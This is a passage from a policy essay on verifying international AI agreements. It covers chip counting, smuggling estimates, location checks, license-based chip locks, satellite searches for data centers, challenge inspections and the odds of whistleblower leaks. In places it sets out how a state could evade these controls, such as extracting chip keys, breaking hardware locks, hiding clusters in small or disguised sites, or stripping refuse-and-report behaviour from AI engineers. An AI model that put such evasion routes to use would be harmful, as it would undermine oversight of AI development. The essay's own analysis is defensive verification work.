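Even a small error in the chip count could hide a large cluster. If the Verifier knows the total of 10 million chips only to within 2%, 200,000 chips could be unaccounted for, enough for 40 clusters of 5,000. To rule out one such cluster, it would need to know the total to within 0.05%.

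Counting errors from different factories may partly cancel out. Suppose ten factories each make a million chips and each count is typically off by 2%, or 20,000. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 20,000 × √10, or about 63,000. If every factory makes the same mistake, the total is off by 200,000. A Prover's omissions all lower the count, so adding more factories would not average them out.

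### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar balance. At a plant that handles plutonium, they take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

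The problem grows with the size of the plant. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1%, or 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the typical error is enough for about ten bombs.

The size of theft that inspectors can detect also depends on how many false alarms they will accept. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the inspectors want to accuse an honest plant no more than 5% of the time, they should raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations) appears to be missing. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft of twice that amount, about 263 kg.

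The same calculation applies to chips. If the typical error in the world total is 200,000 chips, the Verifier should raise an alarm when about 329,000 are missing. It can be 95% sure of detecting a diversion only if about 658,000 or more chips are diverted.

Chips should be much easier to account for than plutonium, since they come in whole units with serial numbers. A factory that records every chip can give an exact total. The uncertainty comes mainly from lost records, front companies and lies. The resulting errors do not follow a bell curve, so the figure of 658,000 is only a rough guide. Missing chips also become outdated within years, while missing plutonium stays usable for centuries.

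### Random checks of declared chips

The balance also fails if a Prover declares chips that are not where it says they are. If it secretly moves 100,000 of its 10 million chips to a hidden site but keeps them on its list, the numbers of produced and declared chips still match. Inspectors have to visit the declared sites to find out that the chips are missing.

They do not need to check all 10 million. As with samples of records, if a fraction *f* is missing, *n* random checks all fail to notice with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For confidence *c*, this must be no more than 1 − *c*, which gives

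*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

| Share of declared chips missing | Missing chips out of 10 million | Random checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed to detect that a given share of chips is missing hardly depends on the length of the list. But the same number of missing chips is a smaller share of a longer list, so it takes more checks to detect. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from a list of 10 million takes about 30,000 checks.

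The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. If they save time by checking all 72 chips in each of five racks, they check 360 chips but make only five random choices. A Prover that removed whole racks would then have a good chance of escaping notice.

The inspectors also have to confirm that each chip they examine is the one on the list. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes smugglers who copied servers' serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection. A signed reply from the chip would be harder to copy than a label. Inspecting all the chosen sites on the same day would keep the Prover from moving one set of chips between them.

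Sampling from the Prover's list can reveal missing chips, but not chips the Prover left off the list. If the Prover declares 9.9 million of its 10 million chips and keeps the declared ones in place, inspectors will find every chip they ask for. To detect the omission of the other 100,000, they should draw serial numbers from the factories' records and ask the Prover to account for each one. With 299 draws, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one undeclared chip. This method still misses any chip the factory never recorded.

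### Chips that have already gone missing

The best evidence on how well anyone can track AI chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

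Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in the allegations that Epoch AI collected. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000.

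The Megaspeed case is a small-scale production balance that leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for. These chips could be in China, in a warehouse or at a site missing from the catalog, and the balance doesn't show which. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

Epoch AI makes two estimates. For the "diversion" estimate, it adds up the chips that left legal supply chains according to indictments and news reports, which comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may have failed, and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result is about 530,000.

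This estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that was detected. Epoch AI estimates that share at about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators detected 80% of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. At 25% it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million.

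The "resale" estimate starts with sales inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal and journalists have interviewed dealers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gives an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

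Epoch AI compares its results with those of Grunewald and Fist at CNAS and of Zakaria at ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. An error in the number of dealers or their sales would therefore affect all three.

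A government may know about the chips smuggled into its country. If China joined an agreement and declared its smuggled chips, the number of unaccounted-for chips would fall immediately. Otherwise, a US Verifier would start with between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and even a perfect chain of custody for new chips would not reduce that number.

Old records could help. Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-use data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Customer records alone can trace chips only as far as the last seller who kept honest records, and in the Supermicro case they would have led to the front company.

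### The tracking share in Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centers that both sides can audit.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing, reports that the plan's supplement on covert projects predicts the two countries would track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and the countries would trace the rest through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

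A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's creators, quotes the supplement more exactly as saying that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% range assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently. The reader puts the middle estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025. A reply adds that this figure does not yet account for the chance that somebody detects the project.

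Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure first to all existing chips and later to China's. Based on totals for the end of 2025, an untracked 1.5% would be 330,000 H100-equivalents of the world's computing, but only about 30,000 of China's. The range in the supplement refers to the world's computing, so 330,000 is the safer figure to plan for.

Plan A's estimate of the share of chips that would remain untracked is also a judgment about an untested future agreement. Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to about 3% of the world's computing power had already been smuggled past US export controls, which is twice the share Plan A expects to remain untracked. Joint inspections would give investigators far more access than they have now, but the investigators would face a government that had a year to prepare, whereas most of the smugglers in Epoch AI's database were companies and individual dealers.

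Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to US rules on addictive medicines and expects it to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. Phones and laptops would be exempt. By the plan's estimate, a Prover would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which it could hardly do in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, the plan calls for considering limits on them or a redesign of their chips.

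### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time, so some researchers want chips to report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal had to go both ways. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

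The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply to a location check, but cannot make it seem closer. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that location checks share the main weakness of attestation, which is that someone could extract the chip's private key. A laptop in Malaysia could then use that key to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

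A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. The Verifier could set a deadline and treat every unresponsive chip as missing, but would then have to send inspectors to many honest owners whose chips had broken down. The check also works only on chips that have the feature, so it cannot locate older chips or chips from a factory that leaves it out.

Location checks suit export controls better than a treaty. To enforce an export ban, the United States needs to know whether a chip is in China. A treaty that limits China's own AI projects would let China keep its chips, so the United States would have to know which building each chip is in. If the delay is uncertain by a tenth of a millisecond, the distance is uncertain by 15 km, so the declared data center and a secret one across the city could look the same.

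Rules on chip location were still limited in 2026. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan brought attention to location verification, as Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported. In January 2026 the government adopted new rules for chip sales. Astral Codex Ten lists five of them, which require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, verify physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. None of the five requires a chip to report its location. In August 2026 IFP was still calling on the government to close gaps in its chip controls, and Kokotajlo included chip tracking in a list of policies he hoped to see.

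### Chips that stop without a license

The parties could make hidden chips useless instead of proving that nobody has hidden any. A licensing body would sign a short license file that allows one particular chip to run for a set time or number of operations. When the license ran out, the chip would stop until it received a new one. The Verifier would not need to find a missing chip as long as this lock worked and nobody renewed the chip's license.

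Each license would have to expire quickly. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 28 hours at its peak rate, or in just under three days at a more realistic 40% of that rate. A hidden cluster with monthly licenses could therefore finish several forbidden runs before its licenses expired. With daily licenses it could not finish even one, but a failure at the licensing body could shut down every data center in the world within a day.

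A Prover could try to break the lock in its own laboratory. Exploiting a flaw in the lock's software might unlock every chip of the same type at once, whereas smugglers have to move chips crate by crate. Someone who stole the licensing body's signing key could license any chip anywhere. A Prover might also request licenses for hidden chips by claiming they were in a declared building, so the licensing body would need inspections or location checks before each renewal.

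*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to protect such a lock. A secure processor beside the AI chip controls what the chip may do, and the enclosure around them destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The paper estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. A year later, Baker and colleagues were more cautious and thought the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

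The Verifier would still have to track existing chips in some other way until their owners retrofit or scrap them.

A milder lock would limit only the connections between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these connections as an important point for enforcement because training the most advanced models requires fast communication between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and very slow links to the outside. A reply of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, so the group could still serve users. In ordinary training, though, chips exchange corrections to the model's weights at every step, and these could come to 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the lock held, someone who stole 40 such groups would have 5,120 chips but could not easily use them for one large training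 run. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this protection.

### Who controls the off-switch

A government may refuse to run its economy on chips that a rival can turn off. Plan A would eventually let both the United States and China halt any AI chip, or would use cruder off-switches if that technology was not ready in time. Either country could cripple the other's AI industry, but would have to expect the other to retaliate in the same way.

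*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, expects both governments to balk at this because a rival's power to shut down their economy would be a concrete and immediate danger, unlike the diffuse and uncertain danger of AI escaping human control. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by triggering a shutdown on both sides. An unstable leader might also trigger one for reasons unrelated to AI.

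The critique also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air, but there is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and the plan has no fixed procedure for settling disputes before someone uses the switch.

The Plan A side replies that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. It argues that openness about research, combined with the mutual threat, would still be significantly better than the present situation. This may be true, but it does not answer the objection that governments would be reluctant to sign.

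Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse harder. But if both countries have to agree before the lock stops a chip, a Prover can keep its hidden chips running by withholding consent. If both instead have to agree before a chip may continue running, either country can shut down the other's chips.

| Signatures needed to renew a license | Can a state keep its own hidden chips running? | Can its rival shut down its declared chips? |
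|---|---|---|
| Its own | Yes | No |
| Its own and its rival's | Only if it deceives its rival | Yes |
| Any two of the state, its rival and a third party | Only if it deceives or wins over one of the others | Only with the third party's help |

A third party looks like the best compromise, but both rivals would have to trust it. According to the critique, neither the United States nor China is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. Longer licenses would also reduce the fear of a sudden shutdown. A country that lost its rival's approval would have weeks to negotiate, but hidden chips would keep running during those weeks too.

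Some governments will prefer to make their own chips. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies working to make the country more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. If Chinese factories left out the lock and admitted no inspectors, their chips would work in a hidden cluster, and a foreign Verifier could only estimate how many they had made.

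## Searching for undeclared facilities with sensors, inspections and insiders

A Verifier that cannot count a rival's chips can still look for the buildings that house them. A large AI data center is hard to build and run without leaving signs. Builders clear land and put up halls, the site uses as much electricity as a small city and turns almost all of it into heat, and the operator has to buy equipment and hire staff.

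*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations. A state can use five without the other side's consent: remote sensing (mostly satellite images), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two rely on chips that report their location or their use. The table covers the methods that could reveal an undeclared site.

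| Sign of a hidden site | What could reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images | The owner may use an existing building |
| Substations, generators, cooling units | Satellite images, building permits | Ordinary factories have similar equipment |
| Heat | Infrared images | Other industry is hot too |
| Electricity use | Grid data, meters | Another large user on the site can mask it |
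| Purchases | Customs and bank records, suppliers | Front companies, chips made at home |
| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | The team may be small and loyal |

### Finding data centers from above

Since 2024, outsiders have located many large data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that covered 13 of the largest sites in the United States when it launched in November 2025. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has since grown to 99 sites, which Epoch AI estimates can supply their computing equipment with 15.7 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share of the world's AI computing at 45% in early November, with a 90% range from 30% to 78%. The share has hardly changed since September, probably because the world's total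 keeps growing.

This percentage doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports or other databases before looking for it in satellite images. For example, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the data centers because the buildings looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. A Prover with a secret site would not announce it, so the analysts would not know which county to search.

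The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding new ones. Even very large data centers may look too much like other buildings. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. But Chinese substations are often indoors, and Amazon's standard data center, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious fans outside.

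A secret data center would also be hard to distinguish from the many others that outsiders have not yet identified. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, more than half of the world's AI computing is at sites missing from its database, though most of the owners are presumably not hiding anything. A government with better satellites and a treaty declaration should do better, because it could exclude the declared sites from its search.

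Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of a site in a rival country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. The estimate draws on satellite images, company disclosures and Epoch AI's knowledge of Huawei's chip supply. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged one building there to be in operation because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans had left colored streaks in the satellite image. Moving fans leave these streaks because many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments.

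### From cooling units to chips

To estimate the size of a data center, Epoch AI counts its cooling units and works out the capacity of each one from its type and the size and number of its fans. Then

power for computing = (capacity of one unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. If a site has 40 units of 3 megawatts each and the overhead is 1.2, it can supply 100 megawatts to its computing equipment. Dividing this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips.

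Epoch AI's method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where the only available comparison was another estimate, its results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these cases, so errors elsewhere may be larger. It estimates that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value could easily be anywhere from 71 to 140.

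Confusing one kind of cooling with another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI's model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

With errors this large, a Verifier could not use images to find 6,000 extra chips at a site with 100,000. It could still use them to expose cruder false statements about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data center, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. Also in April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations.

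The best time to look for an undeclared data center is during construction. A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and before the roof goes on, a Verifier may be able to tell from the floor how many rows of racks the building will hold. Satellite companies keep old images, so the Verifier could also look for construction that took place before the treaty. The Verifier would learn much less if the Prover moved its chips into an old factory.

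### Heat, electricity and money

A data center that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, which its owner can move or spread out but cannot avoid producing. Wasil and colleagues therefore considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites, though they noted that an owner could release the heat into a large body of water.

Infrared satellites have improved since then. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across, which is probably enough to show heat from individual buildings. But the Federation of American Scientists lists applying such images to data centers as a subject for future research. A hot building could also be a steel mill, so the Verifier would need to know what it is supposed to contain.

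National electricity figures are of little use, because a single data center is too small to stand out. China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, and a hidden site drawing 100 megawatts all year would use 0.9 terawatt-hours, less than a hundredth of a percent. Data on a single power line or substation would be far more useful, but the Verifier would have to install meters or obtain the data by espionage. A Prover could also hide the site's demand by placing it inside a power plant or a large electricity user.

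Secret sites are also expensive. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion, including the chips. Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities, and Wasil and colleagues propose that banks also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Customs records could show a country importing far more chips than its declared sites need. Both methods work best on a company that uses foreign banks and suppliers. They would work less well on a state that could pay from a secret budget and use chips from its own factories.

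Baker and colleagues would also have auditors check whether an organization's cash flows add up and whether its stated activities make sense. An AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look. To forge its accounts, a company would need accountants who will keep quiet.

### What an empty search rules out

A search that finds nothing is evidence only against sites large enough for the Verifier to recognize. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones may be in ordinary office or industrial buildings.

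Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has about 1,180. At those densities, a 50-megawatt site could hold between 24,000 and 59,000 H100-equivalents, while a cluster of 5,000 would need only about 4 to 10 megawatts. A rule with a threshold of 5,000 chips would cover many sites that satellite images are likely to miss.

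Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Verifier would recognize 90% of hidden sites above 100 megawatts but only 10% of those around 10 megawatts. If it initially put the chance of a hidden site at 20% for each size, finding nothing would lower that chance to 2.4% for a large site but only to 18% for a small one. The Verifier could reasonably say that there is probably no large hidden data center, but it would have learned little about small ones.

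A Prover with many chips may still be caught if it spreads them across small sites. At the density of the Huawei site, the 330,000 H100-equivalents that might remain untracked under Plan A would fill about 70 sites of 10 megawatts. If the Verifier had only a 2% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. But if all 70 used the same effective disguise, that chance could be close to 2%. A Prover with only one small cluster would avoid the added risk of having many sites.

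The Verifier also needs images of the whole country. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price and nearly $3 billion at $300. A major power could afford this, especially if it had its own satellites. Somebody would then have to examine the images, and the Federation says automatic detection of data centers is still mostly conceptual. Clouds would also hide some regions for much of the year.

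### Whether intelligence services would find a large project

Researchers disagree about how far a Verifier can rely on such searches. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements to their six layers of verification, because a Prover could defeat these methods even if the Verifier used them well, for example by building underground or disguising a data center as another kind of facility. Lennart Heim, one of Baker's coauthors, and Konstantin Pilz had already argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building.

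Scher and colleagues are more confident that states could find the chips. They propose that intelligence agencies and police forces work together to find existing chips, which they consider practical because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A Prover would have to hide the site from satellites, banks, suppliers and its own staff at the same time, and investigators could use a clue from any of these sources to direct the others to the site.

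The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Baker and colleagues also include national intelligence work among their six full layers, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. They rank images low when these are the main evidence. They also agree that avoiding detection by one method can expose a Prover to another. For example, very few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so a Prover that wanted one might have to hire a contractor whose employees could reveal it.

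A major dispute is whether developers can train advanced models across many small sites. Baker and colleagues say this kind of training is becoming more successful. They expect methods that rely on people to remain more effective against it than searches for buildings, because more sites need more accomplices. This is plausible for a network of secret military sites, but if a Prover rented space in 70 ordinary data centers, most of the people working there might not know they were helping to violate a treaty.

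Public evidence can't settle how good intelligence agencies are at finding undeclared facilities. ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government secretly had a credible estimate of China's AI computing. IFP called for the agencies to develop ways of monitoring it, which suggests that the institute did not consider the existing means sufficient. Agencies may know more than they publish, but they can't always use it. An agency that is certain of a violation may be unable to convince the other treaty parties if showing the evidence would expose an informant.

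### Inspections on demand

A suspicious image or a tip becomes much more useful if inspectors can visit the site. Wasil and colleagues suggest "challenge inspections", which a party can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for them.

Under that convention, any member state can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, would instead require at least 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection, which could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers.

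The voting rule would matter even more for AI. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose council would start with only two members, the United States and China. If both had to approve each inspection, a country with a hidden data center could block every visit to it. If an inspection went ahead unless both voted to stop it, either country could inspect the other at will, and might request visits to military bases just to see what is there.

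Inspectors also have to arrive before the host can remove the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before they reach the country, and the host may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, about five days in total. In that time, a well-prepared crew could remove a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would fill 625 servers at eight chips each. The substation, pipes and cooling units would be much harder to remove, but the host could claim that the equipment for the hall had not arrived yet.

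The convention therefore requires the host to start recording, within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, every vehicle that leaves the site. An AI treaty could add satellite images of the roads and much shorter deadlines. A Verifier might also wait to announce its suspicion until a satellite was in position.

During chemical weapons inspections, hosts may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose only some of the rooms to enter. The first two measures would do little harm to an AI inspection, since inspectors can recognize racks of AI chips without reading any files. Limiting the number of rooms could be a serious problem. If inspectors may enter 10 of a building's 40 rooms, they have a 25% chance of finding a cluster that occupies one room and a 78% chance of finding one spread over five.

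No state requested a challenge inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how these rules would work against a host that resisted. Treaties often limit the number of inspections too, the issue that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, allowed 18 a year. If 500 buildings could hold a hidden cluster, inspecting 18 of them at random would give a 3.6% chance of visiting the right one. If other evidence reduced the list to 30, the chance would be 60%.

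### People who might talk

Many people would know something about a hidden data center. Baker and colleagues list researchers, the officials who gave the orders, construction and maintenance workers, suppliers, and purchasing and finance staff. Some would also know about attempts to deceive the Verifier. For example, a Prover would probably need hardware security researchers to break the locks on its chips. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, so a Verifier might be able to speak to most of them.

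A whistleblower needs a safe way to report. Encrypted messages may not help an employee whose computer the state has compromised or whose office has a hidden camera. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the Verifier has secured. Everybody would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. The Verifier could look for employees whom the Prover had left out by checking publications and social media, and by asking whether a team of the stated size could do the work.

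Employees may also know about a violation without realizing that it is one. An engineer might have worked on a cluster and assumed the company had declared it. In the secured building, the Verifier could let the engineer read the parts of the declaration that concern their work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see. The engineer could then report that the cluster is missing from the declaration. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand which questions the Verifier may ask.

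Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Rewards may also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed claims. They also mention asylum, because an employee of a secret state project might care more about getting their family out of the country than about money.

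Interviews can expose people who are trying to hide something. If two engineers invent a story about where they worked last year, they may contradict each other on details. But a well-trained group can rehearse its answers. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose because governments could easily abuse them.

Some proposals would station inspectors permanently at AI companies and data centers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work beside the staff, examine the hardware and question employees. It compares a secret training run under such inspection to an aircraft trying to take off without air traffic control noticing. The comparison suits declared sites, but a hidden cluster would have no inspectors present. Inspectors at declared sites could still find clues to it, for example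 if experienced engineers left for jobs that nobody would describe, or if a company used ideas that none of its known experiments had produced.

The outside evaluators whom Amodei called for in September 2026 would have a similar role inside leading AI companies, but the United States and China have no agreement to place such evaluators in each other's government projects. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but not a person who tells a foreign inspector about a secret government data center. Many countries would prosecute that disclosure as espionage.

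### How likely a leak is

A simple model shows why the number of insiders matters. Let *p* be the probability that one insider reveals the project within a year, and *n* the number of insiders. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of a leak within a year is 78% with 300 insiders and 14% with 30. The table uses the same *p* with Baker and colleagues' counts of the people whom developers credited for three well-known models.

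| Model | Core contributors | Chance of a leak in a year | All contributors | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 35% | 287 | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 67% | 529 | 93% |
| Gemini | 712 | 97% | 1,254 | 99.8% |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out people such as construction workers. A secret project would also try to use fewer people than a company with no reason to keep its team small.

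The results depend heavily on *p*, and 0.5% is only an assumption. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, offers a rough check. Historians know of at least four people at its Los Alamos laboratory who passed secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944 and 1945. If about 3,000 people worked there on average then, the rate was about 0.07% per person per year. That rate would make the chance of a leak within a year 19% with 300 insiders and 2% with 30.

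Los Alamos may be a poor guide, because the Soviet Union was then an American ally and some spies may never have been caught. But it does show that a rival can learn a secret that stays hidden from the public, and a Verifier needs only to learn the secret itself. The wider Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to build. The *n* in the formula should therefore include only people who know enough to give the Verifier a useful lead.

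Insiders may not act independently either. A Prover that chooses loyal people and watches them closely lowers the risk of a leak across the entire group, and the Verifier cannot tell from outside how well this has worked. Suppose the Verifier thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 0.95% or 0.05%. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a leak among 300 insiders falls from 78% to 54%, because a leak is unlikely if *p* is 0.05%.

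A leak also has to reach the Verifier and convince it. If only half of all leaks do both, the 78% falls to 53%. The chance of exposure also depends on how long the secret must be kept. A secret training run with 300 insiders that takes three months has a 31% chance of being exposed before it ends, while a team of 30 that has to keep its secret for five years has a 53% chance.

### When AI does the work

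AI systems can already do much of the programming in AI development, so a future project may need far fewer people. If AI replaced 270 of a project's 300 insiders, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 78% to 14%, assuming the remaining 30 were no more loyal than before. They would probably be more loyal, because the Prover could keep the staff it trusted most.

Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including leaders, builders, maintenance workers and people who oversee the AI systems. Suppose a project has 30 insiders with a *p* of 0.5% and 200 builders, who know less, with a *p* of 0.1%. The chance of a leak within a year would be 30%. Most of the builders would leave once the site was finished, but they could still talk afterward.

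Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A Prover could remove this behavior or never train it in, but it would need people to do so, and they could report the violation. If only a few people are needed, the requirement would add little to the chance of a leak.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, warns that a rival's security services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their informants. It also expects AI to flood the world with false information and possibly make electronic communications less secure, and concludes that human sources will become more important. But they may also become harder to recruit, since a project run mostly by AI would involve few people.

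## Setting an upper limit on what a hidden project could do

Counting chips, searching for buildings and questioning insiders will all miss something. The Verifier can still ask whether the largest system it might have missed could do serious harm. If not, a government can accept the agreement without proof that nothing is hidden.

The inequality *T* − *A* < *m* compares the uncounted chips with *m*, the fewest chips a hidden system would need. In the examples so far, *m* was just the threshold in a rule, such as 5,000 chips. Justifying such a number requires working out what that many chips could do, and how soon.

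### The nuclear model

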